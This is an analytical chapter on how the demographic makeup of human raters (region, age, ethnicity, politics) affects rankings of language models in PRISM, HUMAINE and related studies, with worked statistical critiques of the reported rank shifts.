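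Participants' choices varied far more between prompts than between groups. When judging how well the second model had removed harm, participants chose the rewritten reply 98% of the time on a prompt about moral values and 90% on one about self-defence, but only 9% on one about patriotism. Each criterion had three prompts, so replacing one could have changed the average by more than any overall difference the study measured between regions or languages.

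## PRISM: how the choice of participants changes which model wins

Most of the studies of gender, age and nationality described so far drew their raters from one or two countries. For PRISM, a collection of ratings from late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Of these, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

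Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, and up to four randomly chosen models replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

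All participants came from Prolific, the same research platform that Ali and colleagues used. In the UK and the US, the researchers recruited samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set quotas by country so that places with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were far more varied than the panel of about 40 contractors behind InstructGPT, but 65% were white, 59% had a university degree and 42% were born in the US or the UK.

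The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and early versions of Llama and Mistral, which newer models have long since replaced. Their ranks are useful now only to show how much a ranking depends on who rates the models.

### How far did the ranks move between regions?

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models for all participants together, then for the participants born in each region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among Americans, Meta's llama-7b was seven places lower among people born in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher among people born in Africa.

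To produce each ranking, the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons, counting scores within five points of each other as ties. They then calculated each model's score as the fraction of time it would spend as the favourite in an endless series of challenges. In each challenge, a randomly chosen challenger replaces the current favourite with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against it.

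The researchers also measured how much the scores vary by chance by repeatedly drawing 100 participants at random from anywhere in the world. The top ten models scored about the same in these samples. Any two models were compared only about 14 times in a sample of 100, compared with 168 times in the full data. The paper describes these samples as noisy, and Asia had only 60 participants.

A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could move a model several places in the ranking. If the 21 models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, they would be 1.5 points apart. Each model received about 48 ratings from the Asian participants in the ranking data, so its win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, equivalent to three or four places. The model that chance hurt most would typically fall nearly twice that far.

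| Birthplace | Participants | Reported change | Largest rise or fall to expect by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | palm-2 down 4 | About 3 places |
| Africa | 118 | mistral-7b up 7 | About 5 places |
| Asia | 60 | llama-7b down 7 | 6 or 7 places |

On this assumption, chance could easily explain all of the Asian change, while the African and American changes are a place or two larger than chance would produce. If the models' true win rates were further apart, chance would be a less likely explanation for all three. But the paper highlights these three from nearly 200 changes in rank, covering 21 models in each of nine regions, and the largest of 200 chance changes is likely to be larger than the largest of 21. The changes are therefore weak evidence that tastes differ by region, and the four-place American fall is probably no less reliable than the seven-place changes elsewhere.

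Using the published data, an analyst could repeatedly draw 60 participants at random, regardless of birthplace, rank the models each time, and record the largest change in rank. If shifts of seven places were common, the Asian result would need no cultural explanation.

The regional labels are also imprecise. Of the 60 people born in Asia, at most 18 still lived there, all of them in Japan or South Korea. The African group included 91 people born in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 people in the Middle Eastern group were born in Israel.

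### Different people ask different questions

Participants chose their own prompts, so even a rank change too large for chance would not show that people in one region have different tastes. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and women asked more about gender than men. Of the links between identity and topic that the researchers tested, 11% were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 1%.

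Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusing to discuss a subject lowered a reply's score by about 9 points. Suppose Americans and Chileans have identical tastes, but Americans ask more about abortion. A model that refuses such questions will rank lower in the US, even though both groups dislike refusals equally.

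The researchers reduced this problem by ranking the models only on conversations from people who had held equal numbers of all three types. Topics can still differ within each type, since one person's "controversial" prompt may be about abortion and another's about immigration.

GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and zephyr-7b did significantly better. PRISM's participants were more diverse, but they also discussed values and controversies, while Arena users asked for more help with programming and practical tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the topics.

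A crossed design, in which everyone judges the same items, avoids the problem. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) compare eight datasets of safety ratings, including PRISM. In four of them, people from different countries rated the same items, whereas PRISM participants rated only their own conversations.

Participants gave very different scores even to identical text. By coincidence, a few typed the same prompt and received the same reply. Across 40 such prompt-reply pairs, the highest and lowest ratings of each pair differed by 35 points on average. When one person received two identical replies to the same prompt, the two ratings differed by only about 6 points. The 6-point figure probably understates how inconsistent individuals are, because nearly all of them saw the duplicates side by side rather than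 days apart.

Many of the 40 pairs were also greetings. Eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so such ratings reveal little about their values. Twenty-six of the 40 pairs had only two raters, far too few to compare countries.

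### An experiment on who chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues then asked what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everyone. Ideally they would have trained a new model on each panel's ratings, but that would have been expensive, so they had each panel pick its favourite from the 21 existing models. For the US the experiment went as follows:

1. Draw a panel at random. Four kinds of panel had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample. Three more had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.
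2. Average the panel's ratings of each model and choose the model with the highest average.
3. Find the average rating that a target population gave the chosen model. The target was everyone in the US sample, or only those who were not men, not white or under 45.
4. Repeat with many new panels of the same kind.

The third step gives what the researchers call the population's welfare. Repeating the steps with new random draws gives a distribution of welfare for each kind of panel.

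The researchers compared these distributions using first-order stochastic dominance. One kind of panel dominates another if, for every possible rating, it is at least as likely to choose a model that the population rates that high or higher. Suppose panels of 100 choose a model rated 70 or more in 60% of draws and 65 or more in 90%, while panels of 10 do so in 30% and 70%. If the larger panels are also at least as likely to reach every other rating, they dominate, and anyone who wants higher ratings should prefer them, whatever their attitude to risk. If the smaller panels were more likely to reach 75, neither kind would dominate.

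Larger representative panels appeared to choose better models than smaller ones. Panels of 10 were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly, as one would expect from sampling error.

Narrow panels tended to do worse for the people they left out. For example, representative panels of 100 dominated panels of 100 men on the welfare of the whole US sample. The results were similar for the UK sample and for a version of the experiment that counted how often people chose a model rather than how highly they rated it.

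Panels of 100 white people appeared to dominate representative panels for the population as a whole, but they left non-white people worse off. To see how this can happen, suppose 70% of a population is white and there are two models.

| | White people's rating | Non-white people's rating | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 55 | 65.5 |
| Model Y | 66 | 64 | 65.4 |

A white panel sees a clear four-point lead for X and nearly always chooses it. A representative panel sees almost no difference, so it chooses X and Y about equally often. The population's average rating is therefore slightly higher for the white panel's choices (65.5 against 65.45), but non-white people's average rating is lower (55 against 59.5). An evaluator who looked only at the population average would prefer the all-white panel.

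This may not be what happened in PRISM. White people were still overrepresented in the US sample after the researchers rebalanced it, which would favour a white panel when they calculated the population average. The result could also be due to chance, since the rebalanced sample had only 230 people.

The comparison between narrow and representative panels has another weakness. The researchers used the same ratings to choose a model and to measure how well it suited the population. Suppose a few women happened to have unusually good conversations with one model. If they are on the panel, their high ratings make the panel more likely to choose that model, and then count again as evidence that women like it. A panel of men gets no such advantage when the researchers measure women's welfare. Some of the apparent loss to excluded groups may come from this double counting, which the researchers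 could have avoided by choosing the model with half the sample and measuring welfare with the other half.

The researchers also point out that they can't separate taste from topic here either. Men may have chosen models that suited men's questions.

### Why no model won a majority

No model satisfied most people. In the US sample, the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the replies. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

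The 45% figure comes from choices among up to four replies rather than two, so a model no better than the others would win about 25% of the time. If the other three models are equally strong, a version of the Bradley-Terry model for choices among several options gives the winner a strength 2.45 times theirs, because 2.45/(2.45 + 3) is 45%. It would then beat each of them in 71% of pairwise comparisons, which is a large lead compared with those among the closely matched systems on Chatbot Arena.

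The 45% ceiling does not show that people have lasting differences in taste, either. People with identical tastes would produce the same figure if they all preferred the leading model's reply to 45% of prompts and another model's reply to the rest. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator would have to check whether the same people kept choosing the same models.

### Do groups like different qualities in a reply?

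Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to study which kinds of reply people like, rather than which models they prefer. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, they analysed 7,960 of the conversations, using an automatic classifier to estimate the probability that each reply showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, respect, personal storytelling or toxicity. They then tested whether these qualities predicted people's ratings, and whether the relationship depended on age, gender or ethnicity.

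Participants generally preferred well-reasoned and nuanced replies. The paper states that a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of reasoning and nuance increased a reply's odds of getting the top score by 18%, but its coefficient implies about 11%. The 18% figure is a tenth of the effect of going from 0% to 100%, which overstates the effect of a small change. Replies that told personal stories were less popular.

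Age, gender and ethnic groups largely agreed, with fairly consistent preferences for compassion, respect and expressions of shared interest. The main demographic difference was that people under 45 rated toxic replies and personal stories lower than older people did. Preferences also varied with opinions about AI. Participants who wanted a chatbot to reflect their own values cared less about reasoning and more about curiosity than others did.

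These results make it less likely that large differences in taste caused the changes in rank, but they don't rule it out. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not compare countries, and they divided ethnicity only into white and non-white, which could hide opposite preferences among non-white groups. They also required very strong evidence before reporting a difference, so they may have missed modest ones. The classifier measured only a few qualities, and people may differ over others, such as a reply's political slant.

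### Training a model on a panel drawn by lottery

If the choice of participants affects which existing model wins, it may also affect what a new model learns. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* by training models on different parts of PRISM. Sortition means selecting people by lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies often do.

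The researchers set quotas to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of PRISM's participants. Many panels of 145 qualified, so they used a computer program to design a lottery among them. The program maximized the smallest chance any participant had of being selected, then the second smallest, and so on, so that nobody with a rare combination of traits had a needlessly small chance.

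They trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Version | People | Preference pairs | How the training used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,394 | 57,750 | Every pair counted equally |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | People counted in proportion to their chance of selection |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | One panel drawn by the lottery |
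| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | PRISM's own census-matched US sample |

The researchers compared the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers. The Hard Panel model beat the Full model 61.8% of the time and the US-Rep model 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the Full model only 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The order was the same with smaller versions of Llama.

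Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels produce models that better reflect the public's values, but this doesn't easily explain the difference between the Hard and Soft Panels. They prove that the Soft Panel's training objective is the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representativeness explained the Hard Panel's large advantage, the Soft Panel should have had much of that advantage too.

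Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, enough to go through the full dataset twice. The Hard Panel model therefore trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, and the US-Rep model about 12 times. The ranking followed the amount of repetition, with Hard Panel first, US-Rep second, the two models that trained on each pair only twice behind them, and untrained Llama last. When the researchers retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models for fewer steps, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the Hard Panel model still trained on each pair about 12 times. Training a fifth version on pairs from 145 people drawn at random, without quotas, would show whether the quotas or the repetition made the difference.

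The Soft Panel's small 2-point advantage is also ambiguous, because it could come from the weights or from giving people equal influence before the weights were applied. The Full model gave more influence to people who supplied more pairs.

The confidence intervals also omit the uncertainty from drawing only one Hard Panel. They account for variation in the judge's rankings, but another 145 people might have produced a better or worse model. The panel resembled American adults in age and religion but not in nationality, since only 56 of the 145 were recruited in the US. The final judgments also came from a language model rather than from the American public.

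A later experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did use human judges. It brought back 530 of the original participants in 2025 to compare four models without knowing which was which. A pooled model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, a personalised model had also learned each participant's individual preferences, a third was ordinary Llama, and the fourth only received a description of the user. After the opening prompt, people chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, ordinary Llama 22.0%, and the model given a description 17.7%.

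Training on the pooled ratings brought most of the benefit, and tailoring the model to each person added little. This suggests that PRISM's participants shared many preferences, although much of the pooled model's advantage came from giving longer answers. The experiment does not show whether the panel's diversity helped, because no model was trained on a narrow panel for comparison. The judges had also supplied some of the training data, so people outside PRISM might judge the models differently.

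### Who and what PRISM leaves out

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but all had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. They were also online workers who used a laptop or desktop computer and chose to join a paid study. A Mexican participant who meets these conditions may have more in common with an American participant than with most Mexicans, in which case PRISM would understate the differences between countries.

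The census-matched samples are imperfect even on the traits they were designed to match. After the researchers rebalanced them, some groups were still up to about 7 percentage points too large or too small. The UK sample had too few people over 65, and the US sample included no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Neither sample was matched on income, education or politics.

The researchers instructed the models to reply in 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. Most replies exceeded the limit, and the average was 89 words. Longer replies still tended to score higher, by about 2.7 points per 100 extra characters. Preferences among such short replies may not carry over to the long answers that people often get from chatbots.

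Kirk and colleagues add that some participants may have given the highest score to a bad or offensive model because they expected it to give a more entertaining conversation. Developers had also trained many of the 21 models to avoid certain opinions, so participants could not express a preference for replies that no model would give.

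## HUMAINE: how model rankings differ by age, ethnicity and politics

PRISM had so few people in most of its regional groups that chance alone could move a model several places in a group's ranking. HUMAINE, a project run by the research platform Prolific, has much larger groups but covers only the United States and the United Kingdom. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people compared 28 language models for the project, and that their rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics.

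### Two conversations side by side

Participants chose their own topic and talked to two anonymous models at once. Each message went to both, so people compared replies to the same questions, though a follow-up prompted by one model's reply may have suited the other conversation less well. Participants had to complete at least three turns before voting, and the median conversation had six.

They then answered five questions, each time choosing one model or a tie:

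- which model did the task and reasoned better
- which communicated better
- which adapted more smoothly to the conversation
- which did better on trust, ethics and safety
- which was the overall winner.

The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers merged them into four.

Prolific recruited participants to fill 22 groups, or strata. Six were age bands (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over in each country), eight were ethnic groups, and eight were political affiliations, including Democrat and Reform UK. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's announcement of the first results, gives a target of about 1,000 participants per stratum. Each stratum had its own tournament, in which an algorithm mostly paired models that seemed about equally strong, because those comparisons were the hardest to predict.

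### A Bradley-Terry model with ties and group terms

HUMAINE's statistical model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for the rater's demographic groups. If language model A has an advantage η over B, and ν sets how common ties are, then

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(-η)/Z,

where Z = e^η + e^(-η) + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose A has an advantage η of 0.2 and the tie parameter is 0.23. A then wins 54% of comparisons, B wins 36% and 10% are ties. Excluding ties, A's preference share is 60%. In the ordinary formula, a score difference of 0.4 gives the same share. An advantage here is half the equivalent score difference because the odds of A winning rather than B are e^η divided by e^(-η), or e^(2η).

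The advantage is the difference between the two models' baseline scores plus the scaled sum of three adjustments, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. The sum is multiplied by 1/√3, or about 0.58. Without this scaling, three independent adjustments would typically produce a combined effect √3 times as large as one.

Now suppose that people aged 55 and over like A less than others do, with an adjustment of -0.4 relative to B. Scaling reduces the adjustment to -0.23, so A's advantage in this group falls from 0.2 to -0.03.

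| Raters | Advantage of A | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group adjustment | 0.20 | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Aged 55 and over | -0.03 | 43% | 10% | 46% |

An adjustment this large would be unusual. The statistical model uses partial pooling, which shrinks the adjustments towards zero unless groups differ consistently in the data. It estimates the typical size of an adjustment separately for age, ethnicity and politics, with a prior expectation of about 0.08 for each.

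Finally, to estimate A's advantage in the whole population, the researchers average the adjustments, weighting each by the group's census share. If A's adjustments relative to B are 0.3 for the youngest age band, 0.1 for the middle one and -0.4 for the oldest, and these bands make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults, the average is -0.04. After scaling, A's advantage is 0.18, which gives a preference share of 59%. In a panel that was 60% young and 10% old, A's share would have been about 64%.

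This is post-stratification applied to one trait at a time. It needs the population's age distribution and its ethnic distribution, but not the number of, say, Asian adults over 55. Petrova and colleagues describe all their weights, including the political ones, as census data, but neither country's census includes a question about party, and the paper does not name another source.

### Rankings and ties by age

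Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 came second. The credible intervals of the next few models overlapped, and many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. (Newer models have since overtaken most of them, so the ranks matter here only for how they vary.)

The researchers measured disagreement as the average number of places, up or down, between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

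Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, showed the pattern most clearly. Gemini showed the opposite pattern and ranked first among older participants in both countries.

| Participants | Magistral's rank in the US | Magistral's rank in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 1st | 2nd |
| Aged 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

Older people also chose ties more often. For the overall winner, the share of ties rose from 9.7% among people under 35 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Each group made roughly 4,500 comparisons, so the 2.8-point gap is about four standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce. Ties rose from 32% to 39% on task performance but stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages on communication style.

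Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. But older people may have talked about subjects on which the models were more alike, or may have been more willing to admit that they saw no difference. The algorithm also chose pairs of models separately for each stratum, so older participants may have seen more closely matched models. The statistical model can't represent older people being more willing to choose ties in general, because it uses the same tie parameter for everyone on each question.

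The differences between questions were much larger. Only 10% of judgments of the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% on trust, ethics and safety. People may have found the models equally trustworthy, or the question may not have applied to their conversations, many of which were about sport or cooking. Either way, the trust question needs a larger sample. Detecting a 56% preference with 90% power takes 731 non-tied judgments, or about 810 comparisons for the overall winner and about 2,090 for trust.

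### How much of the age difference could be chance?

Ranks from different groups would differ by chance even if everyone had the same tastes. A stratum had about 2,200 comparisons, so if the algorithm had spread them evenly, each model would have appeared in about 160. Its win rate would then have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, neighbours would be about 1.5 percentage points apart, and chance alone would shift the average model by about two places. On that assumption, the shifts of 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics are not evidence of real differences. Partial pooling probably kept these shifts below two places by removing some of the noise, though the models may also have been further apart than assumed.

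The age result is stronger. The strata were of similar size, so chance should affect age, ethnicity and politics to a similar degree, yet the shift for age was about twice as large. This comparison is still imperfect, because the statistical model shrinks the age adjustments less when the estimated differences by age are larger, which keeps more noise as well as more of the real difference.

A permutation test would give a proper baseline. An analyst would shuffle the age labels among participants, refit the statistical model, record the average shift, and repeat this many times. If shuffled labels rarely produced a shift of 2.8 places or more, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the result. Petrova and colleagues report no such test.

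Magistral's fall with age is suggestive but not conclusive by itself. Neighbouring models in the ranking are 1.5 points apart, so its fall of four places in the US and eight in the UK corresponds to about 6 and 12 points, or roughly one and two standard errors of the gap between two strata. Its appearance in both countries, among different people, makes it more credible, but Magistral is one example picked from 28 models. A better check would be whether the models that fell with age in the US generally also fell with age in the UK.

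On the same assumption, an average shift of 2.8 places equals about 4 points in a model's win rate, enough to reorder closely matched models but not to overturn a large lead. In its first announcement, Prolific wrote that the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. It also described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. The later paper reversed that order, as one would expect if neither trait mattered much.

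Even a real difference in rankings between age groups could reflect what people asked about rather than their taste. Participants chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so older and younger people may have asked about different things. A language model sorted the conversations by subject, but the rank comparison does not adjust for subject.

### Small differences between people, larger ones between rankings

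Prolific later seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026. It reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. Yet DeepSeek's models and the leading Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the reverse was true for Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models.

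Prolific explains that a slight leaning in each person's choices, averaged over thousands of people, can move a model several places in the ranking when the models next to it have nearly the same score.

Suppose one half of a population prefers A in 55% of comparisons and the other half in 45%. Knowing which half a person belongs to explains exactly 1% of the variance in votes, so it is almost useless for predicting any one vote. But a 10-point gap would move a model by six or seven places if its neighbours were 1.5 points apart. A figure of 1% therefore doesn't show that a panel's composition is unimportant. Prolific's 1% also describes how much people wrote in their comments, not which model they chose. The similarly weak links with demographics concern how people combined their answers to the five questions.

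### Raters, strata and missing traits

HUMAINE's formula has terms for groups but none for the individual rater. Petrova and colleagues write that their hierarchical model handles the statistical effects of repeat participation, but group terms cannot capture one person's lasting preferences.

It is hard to tell how often people took part more than once. The paper's 119,890 judgments are five answers to each of 23,978 comparisons, barely more than one comparison for each of the 23,404 reported participants. Yet people could return through Prolific for later rounds and complete the task once for every stratum they belonged to. Either few people did so, or the 23,404 are completed tasks rather than people. The public data identify conversations but not participants, so outsiders can't check. In the later data, 9,681 people had made at least two comparisons and 2,386 had made at least five.

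The missing term probably does little harm here. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.04, as in the earlier invented panel, five comparisons per person would give a design effect of only 1.16. The standard errors would be about 7% too small, whereas in the panel of five raters with 100 comparisons each they were less than half the correct size. Recruiting thousands of people greatly reduces the problem of rater effects, even when the analysis ignores them.

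The strata also overlap. Each of the 22 strata contained between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so together they contained at least 40,656, but only 23,978 comparisons took place. The average comparison counts towards about two strata, and a vote from a young Asian Democrat counts towards three. The statistical model uses each vote only once, but if a language model does well among young people, Asian people and Democrats, these are not three independent findings, because some of the voters are the same.

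To separate the three traits, the model assumes that their effects add up, so that being over 55 changes a Republican's preferences as much as a Democrat's. The researchers checked this assumption using tie rates. Combinations of traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates between subgroups, beyond what the separate traits explained.

These percentages include chance variation, which is considerable in the smallest subgroups. For example, only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK, so their tie rate has a standard error of about 6 points. The largest departure from the additive pattern among combinations of ethnicity and politics in the UK was 8.5 points. Tie rates measure how often people were undecided, so they can't show whether combinations of traits affect which model people prefer.

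HUMAINE has no strata for gender, so it cannot show whether men and women rank the models differently, and its weights do not correct for any gender imbalance. A difference in gender mix between the age groups is unlikely to explain the age result. If the younger group had 20 percentage points more men than the older group, and men and women differed by 5 points in their preference for a model, gender would account for only 1 point of the gap between the age groups. The lack of strata for education and experience with chatbots is more worrying, since both may vary a lot with age.

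The results also cover only two wealthy countries where most people speak English. All the participants came from Prolific, as in PRISM. A 70-year-old who does paid online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, in which case HUMAINE would understate the differences between old and young.

Prolific sells access to its participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that carefully recruited panels give different results from volunteers. Sinha (2025), in *Product Updates*, writes that leading AI laboratories needed the company's experts to evaluate their models, and Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* presents HUMAINE as a service for laboratories and other developers. This interest is a reason to want an independent analysis, which the published votes make largely possible. Prolific has also published results that weaken the case for demographic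 quotas, although it now proposes to measure participants' psychology instead, which would also require recruited participants.

### Age groups in the Creativity Benchmark

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) found little sign of an age difference among 678 people recruited through industry bodies, most of whom worked in advertising, marketing or strategy. The participants made 11,012 comparisons between short texts by 16 language models, such as a campaign idea for Nike or IKEA in under 50 words.

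The models were so close that even the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Rankings were broadly similar in the four age bands from 25 to 64. Large shifts appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 judgments each: people aged 18 to 24 (192 judgments), people aged 65 to 74 (97), and those who gave no age. Bhat and colleagues warn that these shifts may be due to chance.

The model rankings from the group with 192 judgments are very probably noisy. Each model appears in about 24 comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 10 points. That is nearly as large as the gap of about 11 points between the best and worst models' win rates against an average opponent.

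Non-binary participants, who made 128 judgments, produced the most extreme scores. Their Bradley-Terry scores ran from about -0.85 to 0.85, while those of the full panel ran from -0.27 to 0.18. If all 16 models had been equally good, 128 judgments would typically have produced a range of about -0.9 to 0.9. Chance alone could therefore explain the group's wide range, but a reader who saw only the rankings could easily have concluded that its tastes were strong and unusual.

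The agreement among people aged 25 to 64 is more informative but doesn't rule out differences as large as HUMAINE's. People aged 25 to 54 made about 9,600 judgments. If these were evenly divided among the three age bands, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more in a model's win rate. Participants made 16 comparisons each on average, so rater effects would raise that threshold somewhat.

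The difference between the two studies may be real. Advertising professionals of different ages share a training and a job, which may matter more than their ages. They also judged ideas for brands the researchers assigned, whereas HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics. If age affects what people ask more than what they like, it would change the rankings in HUMAINE but not in the Creativity Benchmark. Asking HUMAINE's older and younger participants to judge the same conversations would test this directly.

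### Choosing models when groups disagree

If groups prefer different models, a single ranking has to favour some groups over others. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the ranking with a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being chosen.

An ordinary maximal lottery, a method from voting theory, uses the pooled results of every pair of models to set each model's probability of being chosen, so that no rival would beat the chosen model more than half the time on average. If one model beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each has a one-third probability. Bradley-Terry cannot represent such a cycle because it assigns each model a single strength. A maximal lottery also gives developers no reason to enter several near-identical versions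 of a model, because the versions would only split the original's probability.

Pooling the results still lets a large group outvote a small one. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that prefers A to B in 70% of comparisons, and the other 40% belong to a group that prefers B in 60%. A's overall preference share is 58%, so the ordinary lottery always chooses A.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which makes the worst result in any group as good as possible. In this example it chooses A two thirds of the time and B one third.

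| Choice | Lowest win rate in the first group | Lowest win rate in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 40% |
| A two thirds of the time, B one third | 43% | 43% |

The lowest figure rises from 40% to 43%, but the larger group loses 7 points while the smaller one gains 3. Whether that is fair depends on how much priority the worst-off group should have, which preference data can't determine. A developer can set the method anywhere between the ordinary lottery and the robust one. But if people could choose for themselves, the first group could use A and the second B, and both would be better off than under either lottery. The robust lottery makes most sense when a developer must serve everyone without knowing their preferences, or wants to shortlist good models.

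When Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery split its probability among four models, which improved the result for the worst-off language group on votes held back for testing. Applying the method to HUMAINE brought a similar improvement for the worst-off ethnic group. They grouped HUMAINE's participants by ethnicity and by politics but not by age, the trait with the largest rank shifts.

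The measure of conflict between groups is the probability that two randomly drawn groups prefer opposite models, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. For the five LMArena pairs with the most conflict, this probability was between 42% and 47%.

These figures are less striking than they look. The highest was for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English prompts, with 54 votes, favoured Opus, while Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts, with 32 votes between them, favoured Gemini. The published probability is 2 × 54/86 × 32/86, or 47%. It can never exceed 50%, because the calculation allows the same group to be drawn twice. (The paper's formula excludes this, which would raise the figure to 85%.)

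The measure also ignores how strongly each group prefers a model and how many votes support that preference. Only five votes came from Chinese prompts, so a single vote could have decided which side that group was on. If four groups had no real preferences, English would still end up alone on one side for about one pair in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so if the models were equally good, about 30 pairs would show this pattern by chance. Some models are clearly better than others, which lowers the number expected by chance, but only four of the five pairs show the pattern, which is weak evidence of conflict.

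Rankings that differ by prompt language are also weak evidence that tastes differ, since a model may write worse Polish than English. The improvement on the held-back votes is better evidence of real differences between language groups, but some of it may arise because the robust lottery depends less on chance results for any one model.

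## How much disagreement lies within countries and demographic groups

Two countries can differ on average while people within each country differ from each other far more. In that case, recruiting by nationality would capture only a small part of the range of tastes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement within and between countries in a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also did so on race.

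### Sixty everyday prompts in five countries

The researchers, most of them at Meta, chose 60 prompts of the kind people often send to chatbots, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for productivity tips. Each participant saw a random 20 and, for each, chose the best of four short replies, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One reply was the model's ordinary answer. The researchers picked the other three to express different values, one from each end of a value dimension and a balanced one between them. Professional translators put the prompts and replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

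Two dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts. The political scientists Inglehart and Welzel had derived them from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs:

- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and openness to social change.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

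For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of their faith, and a secular reply might explain that healing takes time.

The researchers scored each choice as 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression reply, 0.5 for the balanced reply and 0 for the traditional or survival reply. They left out choices of the ordinary answer and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The scores looked much alike in all five countries. They centred on the balanced reply, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dimensions, which separate countries in the World Values Survey, did not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts.

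With 3,000 participants, a country's average score has a standard error of about 0.004, so a gap of even 0.02 between two countries would have been clear. The choice of prompts more likely explains the null result than the number of participants does. The World Values Survey covers views on God, abortion and national pride, and a request for productivity tips gives people little chance to express such views. The countries might still differ on prompts about religion or politics, or over qualities that this survey did not vary, such as formality. The finding is therefore compatible with the regional rank shifts in PRISM, where participants chose their own topics.

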